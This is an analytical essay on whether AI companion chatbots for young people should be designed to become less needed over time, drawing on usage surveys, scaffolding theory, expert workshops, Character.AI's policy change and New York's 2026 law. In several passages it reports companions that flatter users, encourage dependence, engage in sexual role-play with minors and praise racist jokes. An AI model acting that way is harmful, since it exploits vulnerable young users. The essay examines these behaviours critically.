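# Designing AI companions for young people to become less needed over time

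## What AI companions are, how young people use them, and what it would mean to need one less

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for an ongoing personal relationship, such as friendship, comfort or coaching. Some apps, including Character.AI, Replika and Nomi, are built for this purpose and let a user talk to a character, sometimes the same one for months. Other companions, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, started out as general assistants and became companions when users began telling them about their day. Young users, meaning those under 18, have adopted both kinds. A good tutor helps pupils learn to manage without her, and designers face the question of whether a companion for a fourteen-year-old should do the same.

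### How a general chatbot becomes a companion

A general chatbot can become a companion without any change to the software. Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, a synthesis of consultations with child-development experts and AI companies, describes how one conversation can move from homework help, to rehearsing what to say to a friend, to looking for comfort when alone. She therefore focuses on how a system behaves rather than on its product category, and writes that a general chatbot "can become a companion in private". Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, similarly count not only Character.AI, Replika and Chai as companions, but also ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude when young people use them to share feelings or role-play social situations instead of finishing a task.

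Most young users mainly use general assistants. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children and media, found in its survey *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) that 40% named ChatGPT as the AI they use most, and another 24% named a Google product. One child wrote, "ChatGPT is my friend." No dedicated companion app appeared in the published list of favourites, but the definition of AI that the children read beforehand didn't include one as an example, so some may not have thought to mention one.

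Some parents don't know that their teenager uses chatbots. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed 1,458 American teenagers and one parent of each for the Pew Research Center in autumn 2025. They found that 64% of the teenagers said they use chatbots, while 51% of the parents thought their teenager did and 28% were unsure. Only 18% of parents were comfortable with a chatbot giving their teenager emotional support or advice.

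Five features help turn a chatbot into a companion. Memory lets the system bring up what the user told it last week. A persona gives it a name, a manner and apparent feelings. Constant availability means it can answer at three in the morning and is never tired or busy. Agreeableness, the tendency to take the user's side, is pleasant but removes the friction through which teenagers learn how they come across to other people. The experts whom Neugnot-Cerioli consulted ranked this among the most serious design risks. Finally, some companions send messages first, such as a notification asking how an exam went. If the user opens the app because of such a message, the visit is poor evidence that they needed anything.

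Conversational style alone affects how children rate a chatbot. Kim and colleagues had 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 read two short chats about a pupil whose group had ignored her ideas for a project. Both chats were about 175 words long and encouraged the pupil to speak to the group. In the relational version, the chatbot used the first person and made promises ("I've got your back no matter what happens"). In the transparent version, it was still kind but pointed out that AI has no feelings, and it talked about what many students go through. On five-point scales, the children rated the relational chatbot higher for emotional closeness (3.62 against 2.83), human likeness (4.03 against 3.30) and trust (3.95 against 3.64). They also preferred it more often than their parents did. The children who preferred it reported weaker relationships with family and peers, and more stress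 and anxiety, than the other children.

According to the paper's abstract, the children found the two styles similarly helpful. But the mean scores for helpfulness, 4.29 and 3.88, are further apart than those for trust, so it is hard to be confident that a plainer style is just as helpful. The children also read someone else's conversation, and only once, so the study doesn't show how strongly a companion would draw them in after six months of their own conversations.

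### What the surveys count

Estimates of how many young people use AI companions depend mostly on how the survey defines them. The best-known figure, nearly three in four American teenagers, comes from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), the survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want" and included ChatGPT and Claude as well as Character.AI, Nomi and Replika, so a teenager who had only once asked ChatGPT whether to reply to a text could have truthfully answered yes.

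Fewer teens use AI companions regularly, or for relationships or emotional support, than have ever tried one. *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, a summary by the California School Boards Association (CSBA), states that 72% had ever used a companion, 52% were regular users and 13% were daily users. "Regular" here means a few times a month or more, which is a low threshold for calling the use a relationship. Use for social interaction and relationships was 33%, and use for emotional or mental-health support was 12%.

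Pew asked teenagers about chatbots and what they used them for, but not about companions. The questionnaire (Pew Research Center, 2026) gave ChatGPT, Copilot and Character.ai as examples, so it grouped a companion platform with a general assistant and an office tool. About three in ten teenagers used a chatbot daily, according to *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Pew Research Center, 2025), which draws on the same fieldwork. More than half had used chatbots to look up information or get help with schoolwork, while McClain and colleagues found that 16% had ever used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Black teenagers were more likely to have used them for emotional support (21%) than Hispanic (13%) or White (8%) teenagers.

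Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Its definition of AI is the broadest of all and includes image generators, writing assistants and the summaries that appear above search results. By that definition, 86% of the children were AI users, while 67% had used a chatbot. Of the AI users, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI. The share rose with age, from 29% of users aged 9 to 12 to 48% of those aged 16 and 17.

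British figures are lower, at least on friendship. In *Children's Online Experiences* (2026), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, 56% of children aged 8 to 17 had used AI, and 11% of those users had treated it as someone to talk to or "as a friend". (Ofcom's web summary, *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), gives the 11% as a share of all children, which nearly doubles it, but the full report twice gives it as a share of users.) In *Me, myself & AI* (2025), by the British online-safety charity Internet Matters, 35% of children who use chatbots said that chatting with one feels like talking to a friend, and 23% had sought advice. Feeling that way falls short of using a chatbot as a friend, but 12% of these users said they had no one else to speak with.

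Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites a nationally representative survey by the Rithm Project in which 18% of American teenagers used AI for personal and relational support. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026), published by the American broadcaster NPR in October 2026, reports new data showing that nearly half of children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or companion, and nearly three-quarters had done so by age 13. *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026) gives a headline figure of four out of five teenagers, but this combines schoolwork with emotional support, so it is not a rate for emotional support alone.

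The figures for personal use are easier to compare as shares of all children than as shares of users. For Ofcom, Internet Matters and the first two Common Sense Media rows below, that means multiplying the published share of users by the share of children who use the technology at all.

| Source | Who | What the children reported | Share of all children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | UK, 8–17 | Having used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend" | about 6% |
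| McClain and colleagues | US, 13–17 | Ever getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
| Internet Matters | UK, 9–17 | Having sought advice from a chatbot | about 15% |
| Hopelab, citing the Rithm Project | US teenagers | Using AI for personal and relational support | 18% |
| Common Sense Media, 2026 | US, 9–17 | Ever discussing feelings or personal problems with AI | about 32% |
| Common Sense Media, 2026 | US, 9–17 | Doing so at least weekly | about 11% |
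| Common Sense Media, 2026 | US, 9–17 | Choosing a chatbot first, before any person, for feelings or personal problems | 5% |

Much of the spread from 6% to 32% seems to come from wording. "Discussing a personal problem" covers one complaint about a teacher, while "getting emotional support" requires the teenager to think of the exchange as support, and "as a friend" requires even more. Emotional use quite possibly grew in the six months between Pew's 12% in autumn 2025 and Common Sense Media's 32% in March 2026. But the questions differ too much to infer a near tripling, or any growth, from these two numbers, and the ages differ as well.

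The last two rows are probably the useful ones for the design question, because a child who has only tried a companion once has no reliance to reduce. Perhaps one American child in ten talks to AI about personal matters every week, and one in twenty would go to a chatbot before any person; 56% would go to a trusted adult first and 32% to a friend. Unhappy and lonely children are more likely to choose the chatbot. Common Sense Media found that it was the first choice for 16% of those who rated their happiness at 6 out of 10 or lower, against 2% of those who rated it at 9 or 10, and for 14% of those who often feel lonely, against 3% of those who rarely or never do. We can't tell from one survey whether the loneliness or the chatbot came first. Either way, a companion designed to step back would often be doing so with a child who reports having a hard time.

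### Three things that could decline

Users rely on a companion when they turn to it for something they want or need, whether or not this does any harm. Dependence is reliance that they find hard to reduce, or that crowds out abilities or people they need. For example, a girl who asks a chatbot for advice every Friday relies on it. She also depends on it if she struggles to get through a Friday without it, or if she has stopped asking her sister for advice.

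Survey measures of dependence do not follow this distinction closely. Common Sense Media counted children as showing signs of dependency if they agreed with at least one of three statements: that a month without AI would be hard, that homework is difficult to start or complete without it, or that AI sometimes understands them better than most people do. It found signs in 29% of young AI users and 52% of daily users. The question about a month without AI is a reasonable test of whether reliance is hard to reduce. Feeling understood by a chatbot is different, though it might well lead to such reliance, and trouble with homework has more to do with AI as a tool than as company. Because the measure combines all three, the 29% figure is not an estimate of how many children depend on a companion.

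"Needing a companion less" is also a loose phrase, because it could mean a drop in at least three things. The simplest is time spent, measured in minutes or visits. Help given per episode is how much of the work the companion does each time the user turns to it. For example, it gives much more help by writing an apology for her than by asking what she wants to apologise for. Felt need is how hard the user thinks it would be to go without the companion.

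The time a young person spends with a companion, the help it gives and her felt need for it can move in opposite directions. Suppose a fourteen-year-old has quarrelled with a friend, and in September she spends an hour every Sunday with a companion that drafts her messages. By March she writes every message herself, and the companion only reads it and replies that it sounds fine, which takes two minutes. She spends much less time with the companion and gets much less help from it, but she now sends nothing to anyone until it has approved the message, and when the app is down for an evening she leaves her friends unanswered. Her felt need has gone up, though someone who measured only minutes would call this a success.

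Young people can also use AI often without feeling that they need it, so frequency of use is a poor measure of need. Among the children in Common Sense Media's survey who use AI every day, 42% said a month without it would be hard, and only 11% said very hard, so most expected to manage. Of these daily users, 65% said they usually try to solve a question themselves before turning to AI, compared with 77% of all users. However, much of this daily use is for schoolwork and entertainment, and a month without a confidant may feel quite different from a month without search summaries.

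### Four answers

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about what to build. One option is the fading companion, whose stated aim is for its user to need it less over time. Another is to keep companions away from minors altogether. A more permissive version would allow minors only tool-like chatbots, which stick to bounded tasks and have no persona, no simulated feelings and no claims of friendship. The last option is to allow companions that stay for as long as the young person wants them, as an old friend might.

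## The case for companions that fade

Supporters of fading companions base their argument on research about teaching, particularly how adults help small children with things they can't yet do alone. A good teacher gives this help for a while and then stops. They want a companion to give teenagers the same kind of temporary help with their social and emotional abilities.

### Scaffolding

Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist of the 1920s and 1930s, thought that testing what a child can do alone leaves out something important. Two children may solve the same problems unaided, yet one may get much further than the other with an adult's guidance. Vygotsky called the distance between what a child can do alone and with guidance the zone of proximal development. He wrote that it contains "functions that will mature tomorrow" (reprinted in New Learning Online's *Vygotsky on the Zone of Proximal Development*).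 According to *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* (Pea, 2004), he considered this potential a better guide for teaching than the child's unaided level. In the newly translated *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age* (2017), Vygotsky also criticised the view that schools should wait for memory and attention to mature before they teach arithmetic. Supporters of fading could use the same reasoning to argue for helping a shy thirteen-year-old now instead of waiting until she is eighteen.

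Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, later used the word "scaffolding" for the way a tutor helped children aged three to five build a wooden pyramid that was too hard for them alone. The tutor handles the parts the child can't do, so the child can concentrate on the rest. Stone (1998), in *The Metaphor of Scaffolding*, notes that the 1976 paper did not explicitly refer to Vygotsky, and that the education researcher Courtney Cazden first connected scaffolding with his work in 1979. Stone also points out that the metaphor fails in one respect, because builders need the same scaffold again for the next similar building, whereas a child who has understood how the pyramid goes together needs less help with the next one.

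Wood and his co-authors identified six things a tutor does. They also apply quite easily to a social problem, as these invented examples illustrate.

| What the tutor does | What a companion might do for a fourteen-year-old who has quarrelled with a friend |
|---|---|
| Gets the learner interested in the task | Asks whether she wants the friendship back |
| Simplifies the task | Suggests starting with one sentence about her own part in the quarrel |
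| Keeps the learner on course | Returns to the apology when she begins to list her friend's faults |
| Points out what matters in the attempt | Mentions that her draft apologises for the friend's feelings but not for what she did |
| Keeps frustration under control | Reassures her that most apologies feel awkward |
| Demonstrates a good solution | Shows her an apology for a different quarrel |

The theory included emotional support from the beginning, since keeping frustration under control is a form of it. But the tutor calms the child so that the child will keep building. A companion that soothes the girl until she no longer feels like sending the apology comforts her but provides no scaffolding.

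Researchers soon looked at social skills too. In a study that Stone describes, Hodapp, Goldfield and Boyatzis (1984) watched 17 mothers play turn-taking games with their babies every month from age 8 to 16 months. When a baby was new to rolling a ball, the mother held out her hands to show she was ready to catch it. She did this less as the baby got better at the game.

In *Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction*, Van de Pol, Volman and Beishuizen (2010) reviewed a decade of research and identified three properties that distinguish scaffolding from other kinds of help. Contingency means that the helper adjusts the help to how the learner is doing, giving more after a failure and less after a success. A printed list of conversation tips can't do this. Fading means that the total amount of help decreases over time. Transfer of responsibility means that the learner takes over running the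 task, including deciding whether the result is good enough.

A companion can fade without the young person taking over responsibility. The girl who came to write all her own messages still relied on her companion to judge whether each one should be sent.

### Support that stays

Roy Pea was a doctoral student in Jerome Bruner's laboratory at Oxford around the time the term "scaffolding" first appeared. By 2004 he thought his colleagues were using it for almost any kind of support. Pea argues that support must fade to count as scaffolding. He calls support that never fades "distributed intelligence", a lasting division of labour in which a person and a tool accomplish something together. Climate scientists, for example, don't plan to give up their visualisation software once they understand the climate.

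The distinction matters because good performance looks much the same in both cases. Pea commented on four articles about software that guides pupils through scientific inquiry with prompts and templates, and was struck that none reported what happened when the support faded. Pupils who produced well-formed explanations with the software might have understood them, or they might have been like Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from its owner. A teenager who sends tactful messages with a companion's help raises the same doubt, and only her independent performance, meaning what she can do without help, could settle it.

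Pea offers at most partial support for companions that fade. He doesn't think a lasting division of labour is worse than scaffolding. Where people can count on having the tool, he asks "Why fade?" and calls the insistence on fading "somewhat Puritanical". He suggests weighing the risk of losing the support against the effort of learning to do without it. By that test, most people can easily justify continuing to rely on a calculator.

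Supporters of fading therefore have to explain why making up with a friend is something young people should learn to do unaided, like walking, rather than leave to a tool, like long division. I think the best explanation is that it differs from long division in two ways. Much of social life happens in corridors and at dinner tables, too fast for anyone to consult a chatbot. Someone who receives an apology also generally wants it to come from the friend who hurt her, and may feel cheated to learn that a companion composed it.

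### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the case for fading looks like this:

1. Adolescence is a time for building certain abilities, such as starting friendships, repairing quarrels and calming oneself down.
2. A companion can help a young person practise these abilities.
3. Help that stays can take the place of the practice.
4. The companion should therefore give less help as the young person becomes more able.

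Few people on any side dispute that adolescence is for building social abilities. Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker write in *Risks and Consequences of Children’s Use of Social AI*, a May 2026 commentary in JAMA Pediatrics, that teenagers learn the norms of romance through observation, experience and feedback. They add that difficult, vulnerable moments with other people build trust, resilience and social competence. People who want to keep companions away from minors start from the same belief about adolescence, so it gives no reason to prefer one view over the other.

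The claim that a companion can support practice is more open to doubt. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, suggest that people could rehearse difficult conversations with a companion before having them for real. They also cite promising work in which autistic adolescents used a voice assistant to practise conversational skills. But practice in one activity doesn't always carry over to another. Vygotsky describes experiments by Woodworth and Thorndike in which adults who had learned to judge short lines still could not judge long ones. He contrasts this with the German psychologist Kurt Koffka's view that a learner picks up a principle that applies well beyond the original exercise. A companion is an imperfect substitute for a classmate because it answers at once and never sulks. The most direct test of the claim is whether companion users end up with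 better social lives.

The same evidence bears on whether lasting help displaces practice. Radesky and colleagues argue that teenagers who avoid being vulnerable with other people lose practice at it. Knox and colleagues describe one way this could happen. If an app lets users restore a companion to an earlier state, they can undo an argument and never have to learn how to repair one. Knox and colleagues also suspect that a companion that is always fond of its user may lower the user's tolerance for friction with people. They present both links as speculative hypotheses for others to test. The premise is only that lasting help *can* replace practice, but a rule that every companion for minors must fade would be justified only if this happened fairly often.

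Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Reducing the help must also leave young people able to manage, which experiments on gradual withdrawal can test, and it must not hurt them more than it teaches them, which studies of how companion relationships end can examine. Planning the fading may also be unnecessary. Research on the blankets and soft toys that the British paediatrician Donald Winnicott called transitional objects is relevant here, since a child may simply lose interest in one.

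A further difficulty is that the argument gives two reasons for a companion to step back, and they can conflict. The user may have become able enough not to need the help, or the companion may be taking up time or trust that would otherwise go to people. If a boy keeps failing to make friends and spends his evenings with a companion, the principle of contingency implies that it should help him more, while the concern about displacement implies that he should soon spend less time with it. A designer could try to satisfy both by offering him more coaching and less company. But a companion that faded only as ability grew would stay longest with the users who were struggling most, and Common Sense Media's survey suggests that lonely children are already the most likely to turn to a chatbot first.

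### What its supporters ask for

Knox and colleagues, an interdisciplinary group mostly at the University of Texas at Austin, offer the fullest proposals about endings. They count "the absence of natural endpoints for relationships" among the harmful traits of companions. Human relationships end when people move away, change their priorities, fall out or die, but software can go on indefinitely, and a company that earns money from its users has a reason to let it. Some Replika users report guilt about deleting or neglecting their companion, as if they were abandoning someone.

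Their paper also contains what may be the best answer to the complaint that fading is paternalistic. They distinguish what users want now from what users want for themselves on reflection, and compare a companion that serves only the immediate wish to someone who hands a cigarette to a smoker who is trying to quit. A teenager can want to talk to her companion tonight and also want to become someone who could do without it. If she does want both, a companion that fades is helping her with one of her own aims. (If she doesn't, the comparison gives no support for fading, and nobody should assume that she does.)

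Their recommendations on healthy endings include these:

- The companion could mature over time, showing more independence and fewer of the behaviours that make users dependent.
- It could develop a preference for long periods of downtime.
- Its story could reach a conclusion, as when some Tamagotchi virtual pets found a partner and left.
- It could leave for a happy reason, such as exploring other activities, so that the user feels less guilt.

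These proposals make the companion, rather than the user, more independent, mainly to free users from the feeling that it needs them. That feeling is a real burden for some, but it is a different problem from needing the companion. None of the proposals depends on what the user has learned, so a companion could leave on schedule when a fourteen-year-old is no better at apologising than when she first opened the app. A story about a chatbot's wish to travel is also hard to reconcile with the separate advice that companions should be open about being computer systems. For a child, I would put openness first.

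Other parts of the paper come closer to scaffolding. Knox and colleagues recommend role-play and coaching that build skills for use with other people, and companions that encourage time with friends and family. For young users, they suggest disabling romantic and sexual role-play and adding friction to very heavy use. But in one of their example replies, to a user going out with friends, the companion ends with "I'll be here when you get back." The reply is kind and supports the friendships, but in it the companion promises to stay. The researchers describe all their recommendations as preliminary.

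In an essay for the Technical University of Munich on child-centred AI, Gökçe Şahin applies the theory of scaffolding to AI learning tools. Şahin argues that these tools should give hints before complete answers, fit their explanations to what the child already knows, and "gradually fade support" as the child becomes competent. The essay also raises the possibility that shy children, or those whose development limits their contact with others, could practise social skills with an AI and become more confident with their peers, but it doesn't propose that such a companion should fade. The case for fading companions combines these two ideas.

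Radesky and colleagues, at the universities of Michigan and Washington and at New York University, want AI products for young people to limit features that promote engagement, such as notifications and leaderboards, and to provide scaffolding "so that they build skills, not dependence". They think a product should build rapport only for a specific purpose, such as tutoring or therapy, and should never try to build attachment for its own sake. They don't explicitly call for help to be reduced gradually, though "scaffolding" implies this if Pea is right. A tool-like chatbot that coached a teenager through one hard conversation and then closed could meet their standard just as well as a fading companion, and perhaps more easily. For teenagers who go to AI for companionship, Radesky and colleagues advise clinicians to address the underlying difficulty and help them find offline activities that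 match their interests.

### Friendship as a task

The main objection is that friendship isn't a task that anyone masters. A tutor's work is finished once the child can build the pyramid, but a woman of forty who is very good at friendship still wants friends, and she would feel hurt if one withdrew because she was coping so well. On this view, designers who plan for a companion to leave have misunderstood what the young person came for.

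Supporters can reply that only the help with particular abilities fades. In the autumn, the companion suggests wording for a girl's apology to a friend. By the new year, it asks what she wants to tell her friend, and by spring, she tells it about a quarrel after she has already dealt with it. The companion need not become colder as it helps less. Similarly, the mothers in the study of ball games held out their hands less often as their babies improved, but kept playing.

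This reply seems right to me, but it concedes a lot. If the help is all that fades, scaffolding theory gives no reason for the companion to leave or for the girl to visit it less often. Suppose she can now handle her quarrels and still talks to it on Friday evenings because she enjoys it. Anyone who wants those conversations to end has to show that they displace something better, and scaffolding theory doesn't help with that.

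The reply also depends on someone being able to tell when a young person has gained an ability. That is easy to check when the task is building a pyramid, but no one has set a standard for making up with a friend. Pea says researchers must show, for each learner, that the software takes her beyond what she could do alone, and what kind of fading she needs to keep performing without it. Even in classrooms, where teachers set the tasks, van de Pol and colleagues found few studies on whether scaffolding works. The results were encouraging, but measurement was the main challenge.

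Comfort is the hardest case. A boy whose companion calms him after a bad day at school also needs to learn to calm himself, and a tutor would gradually leave more of the calming to him. But friends comfort one another throughout their lives. Adults who can calm themselves still ring someone after a bad day, so a boy who wants to talk may already have learned to do so too. A companion could reasonably stop walking him through breathing exercises he knows by heart. Whether it should also become less willing to listen depends on whether he has other people to tell.

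## The case for preventing the attachment: no companions for minors, or only tool-like chatbots

A companion designed to become less needed still lets a young person grow attached to it first. Many child-safety advocates would rather prevent that attachment. If a girl never grows close to a chatbot, nobody has to judge when she is ready to rely on it less, its withdrawal can't hurt her, and she doesn't need a company to let her go on time. Some advocates want to keep companions away from minors altogether, while others would let minors use chatbots that behave like tools.

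### Keeping companions away from minors

Common Sense Media, whose surveys supplied many of the usage figures above, also campaigns on the issue. In April 2025 it worked with Stanford's Brainstorm Lab for Mental Health Innovation to test Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other products. It concluded in *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) that nobody under 18 should use them.

According to The Markup (2025), testers found that companions responded to racist jokes with adoration and engaged in sexual role-play with users of any age. A better-built product might do neither. But the testers also worried that teenagers form one-sided attachments easily and may use a companion to avoid the difficulties of making real friends. Only the second concern counts against designing companions to fade, because it applies just as much to a polite, well-tested companion.

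Common Sense Media leaves some room for a different kind of product. In *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, it says the dangers of companions outweigh their potential "at least in their current form". Its review of Character.AI acknowledges that companions may help with loneliness, though it considers the evidence weak. A supporter of fading could accept Common Sense Media's position as a temporary rule until someone builds a companion that demonstrably does better.

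In October 2025, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced the GUARD Act, a federal bill to keep AI companions from minors. According to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office, the bill would ban companies from giving minors companions that simulate interpersonal relationships or emotional interactions. It would also require every chatbot to disclose that it is neither human nor a professional, and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. The ban would probably cover a companion that comforted a boy after a bad day, even if it were designed to become less needed over time.

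The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill at the end of April 2026, by 22 votes to 0 according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. The full Senate appears not to have voted on it. In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals on children's online safety, covering chatbots among other things. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that the proposals conflict with a package the House had already passed, so it is hard to predict which chatbot rules Congress will adopt, if any.

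Character.AI imposed a similar restriction on itself. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that the company announced on 29 October 2025 that users under 18 would lose "open-ended" chat with its characters by 25 November. BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids* describes open-ended chat as free back-and-forth in which the chatbot asks follow-up questions to keep the conversation going. Teenagers could still use the characters as a creative tool for making videos and stories.

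Character.AI said it was ending open-ended chats for under-18s because of questions about "how teens do, and should, interact with this new technology", according to The American Bazaar. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* adds that regulators, safety experts and parents had given the company feedback. Several families had also sued, some over teenagers' suicides. The chief executive, Karandeep Anand, denied that specific safety concerns prompted the decision and pointed to how little anyone knows about the long-term effects of these conversations. That uncertainty is a reason for caution about any companion, including one designed to become less needed over time.

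In the weeks before the deadline, Character.AI limited teenagers to two hours of chat a day and then lowered the limit. It timed these reductions to the deadline, regardless of whether a teenager had learned anything or had anyone else to talk to, so they resembled fading only in that chat time decreased.

### Keeping the chatbot a tool

Neugnot-Cerioli, whose synthesis for the organisation Everyone.AI came out in March 2026, thinks that teenagers should have access to AI but that most of what they now use was made for adults. She proposes changing how the systems behave.

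Her team spent about six months on the work. They first asked AI companies which decisions they found hard, such as how human a persona should seem, how often a chatbot should remind users that it isn't a person, and whether to limit the length of conversations. They then consulted specialists in adolescent development, mental health, education and children's rights. Companies, child-safety groups and academics met at a two-day workshop called the iRAISE Lab, and a wider group that included the French government, UNICEF, OpenAI and Google heard the ideas at a Paris Peace Forum session in October 2025. The result is organised expert opinion, and Neugnot-Cerioli acknowledges that it can't establish how chatbots affect teenagers in the long run.

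The developmental argument is that young people learn from social friction. Suppose a boy makes a joke about a friend's haircut, expecting a laugh, and the friend walks off. Psychologists call the gap between what he expected and what happened a prediction error, and it prompts him to revise his idea of what the friend finds funny. Teenagers are especially sensitive to this kind of feedback. If a chatbot tells him the joke was fine and the friend overreacted, he learns less from the experience. Neugnot-Cerioli therefore regards feeling better after a chat as poor evidence that the chat did any good.

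This argument is strong against chatbots that always agree, but weaker against companions in general. The boy loses friction only if the companion softens what happens with his friends or takes time he would have spent with them, and a boy who eats lunch alone every day has very little friction to lose.

The workshop also tried to identify what makes a chatbot feel like a relationship. Participants wrote two replies to a teenager who had fought with her best friend because the friend got jealous when she talked to other people. Both replies gave her the same script for a calm conversation. The cooler one suggested turning to a trusted adult if she felt stuck. In the warmer one, the chatbot said it was "really sorry", claimed to have gone through the same thing at her age, and asked her to report back so they could plan her next message. Participants consistently judged the warmer reply riskier,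 even though its advice was just as sound.

From exercises like this the team built a gradient, running from tool-like to relationship-like behaviour. In the workshop version, three groups of cues move a chatbot along it:

- **Human-like cues** suggest an inner life, for example by mentioning feelings, intentions or physical sensations.
- **Relational cues** place the chatbot in the teenager's social world, through claims of loyalty, exclusivity or a shared past.
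- **Feedback** either helps the teenager think or simply rewards her with approval.

The team later revised these groups, partly because raters needed to distinguish a supportive tone from agreement, flattery and real scaffolding. Designers can adjust the cues through the chatbot's persona, tone and memory, reminders that it is a machine, limits on time or turns, and whether it gives answers or hints. They also decide how it responds to sensitive disclosures and when it directs a teenager to human help.

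People playing the part of chatbots wrote the workshop's replies, and no teenager used either version, so the exercise shows what experts consider risky. Kim and colleagues' experiment supports the experts' view, since the children in it felt closer to the warmer chatbot, but neither study measured dependence.

The two replies also show a limit of tool-like design. The cooler chatbot, like the warm one, gave the girl a complete script. If she gets one after every quarrel, she may learn no more than she would from a warm companion, and come to need the chatbot just as much. A tool-like style reduces the emotional pull but doesn't determine how much help the chatbot gives. Neugnot-Cerioli recognises this and favours coaching that rehearses a conversation and then sends the teenager back to her friends. A good tool-like chatbot would therefore need scaffolding as well.

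Participants agreed on seven limits for users under 18. They ruled out romance and sexual content, claims of exclusivity, ambiguity about being a machine, constant agreement, and tricks that discourage the user from leaving. They also wanted cautious answers when the chatbot has little information about the situation, and a clear route to human help when a user discloses something such as self-harm. They did not agree on empathy, since warmth may help a teenager seek help or make her dependent. An openly artificial companion that remembered its user, encouraged her and gradually gave less help could probably stay within all seven limits.

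### New York's law

New York went further with S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the bill, which Gonzalez developed with the attorney general's office and Common Sense Media. Supporters cited both specific tragedies and the worry about attachment. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, Bores cited Adam Raine, a teenager whose family attributes his suicide to conversations with ChatGPT. In *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, Yanes (2026) quotes the president of the state teachers' union, who wanted children to "build real human connections" without technology getting in the way.

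The New York State Senate bill *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) defines a "covered AI companion" very broadly, as any generative AI system that people can talk or write to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". Both ChatGPT and Replika fit this definition. The exemptions are narrow. They cover systems that a business uses internally, and systems offered solely for customer service or for efficiency, research or technical help. Systems in the second group are exempt only if they can't respond on any other topic.

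A minor is anyone under 18. A company can't avoid the rules by never asking users' ages. Although the law mentions operators' "actual knowledge" that a user is a minor, a company may offer the barred features only after using an approved method to determine that the user isn't one. Users whose age hasn't been checked therefore get the restricted version, as the governor's office confirmed in an announcement that Stanciuc (2026) describes in *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*. A company can accept a user's own statement that she is a minor, but it has to verify a claim to be an adult. It must offer more than one way to check, including at least one that either works without government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company.

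The text lists twelve categories of barred features. For minors, a covered chatbot may not:

- (a) suggest that it is human or alive, or that it feels human emotions;
- (b) state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a role as an authority figure;
- (c) present output as its own opinions or make emotional appeals;
- (d) engage in flattery or sycophancy;
- (e) raise the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response to what the user wrote;
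- (f) use information about the user's health, well-being or personal matters that the user gave more than twelve hours ago or in any earlier session;
- (g) deceive minors about being a machine without feelings;
- (h) simulate companionship or deceive minors in other ways that the attorney general identifies by regulation;
- (i) endorse, promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse;
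- (j) encourage secrecy, isolation or the avoidance of professional or adult help;
- (k) put engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails;
- (l) produce or facilitate sexually explicit material or child sexual abuse material.

The attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, repayment of profits and an order to stop. A court can also order a company to destroy data it obtained unlawfully and any algorithm trained on that data.

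Anyone who wanted to build a responsible companion could easily accept items (i) to (l). The first eight matter more here because they prohibit many of the things that ordinarily make a chatbot feel like a friend.

### Would the law allow a companion that fades?

Fading depends on memory, because a tutor who forgot every lesson couldn't tell whether a pupil needed less help than last month. If a girl told a companion in September that she had quarrelled with a friend and struggled to apologise, item (f) would bar it from using this in October. Even asking how the apology went would be unlawful, since the question draws on an earlier session. Hochul said at the signing that chatbots could no longer "keep" sensitive health information about minors, as LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The text instead bars *using* it, which is enough to stop a companion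 from adjusting to the girl's progress.

A company might get around this by storing only a setting, such as "give hints before examples", though a court might decide that a setting derived from what the girl confided still uses that information. A more promising option is for her to keep her own notes and show them to the chatbot at the start of each session, because it would then be learning the information afresh. She would also be keeping track of what she can do, which is the responsibility that scaffolding is supposed to hand over to her. But a fourteen-year-old who reliably keeps notes on her own social progress may not be among those who most need the help.

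Expressions of care are harder to keep within the law. A message such as "I'm proud of you" implies both a feeling and a relationship, so it conflicts with items (a) and (b). Telling a girl "That sounds like a hard day" after she has described one would probably be lawful, since it responds to her directly and claims no feeling. Item (b) could be a problem even for a rather impersonal product, because a chatbot that calls itself her coach may be implying a professional relationship. Farewells would also be awkward, because the story endings that Knox and colleagues suggest, in which a companion leaves for some happy reason of its own, rely on the pretence that New York bars.

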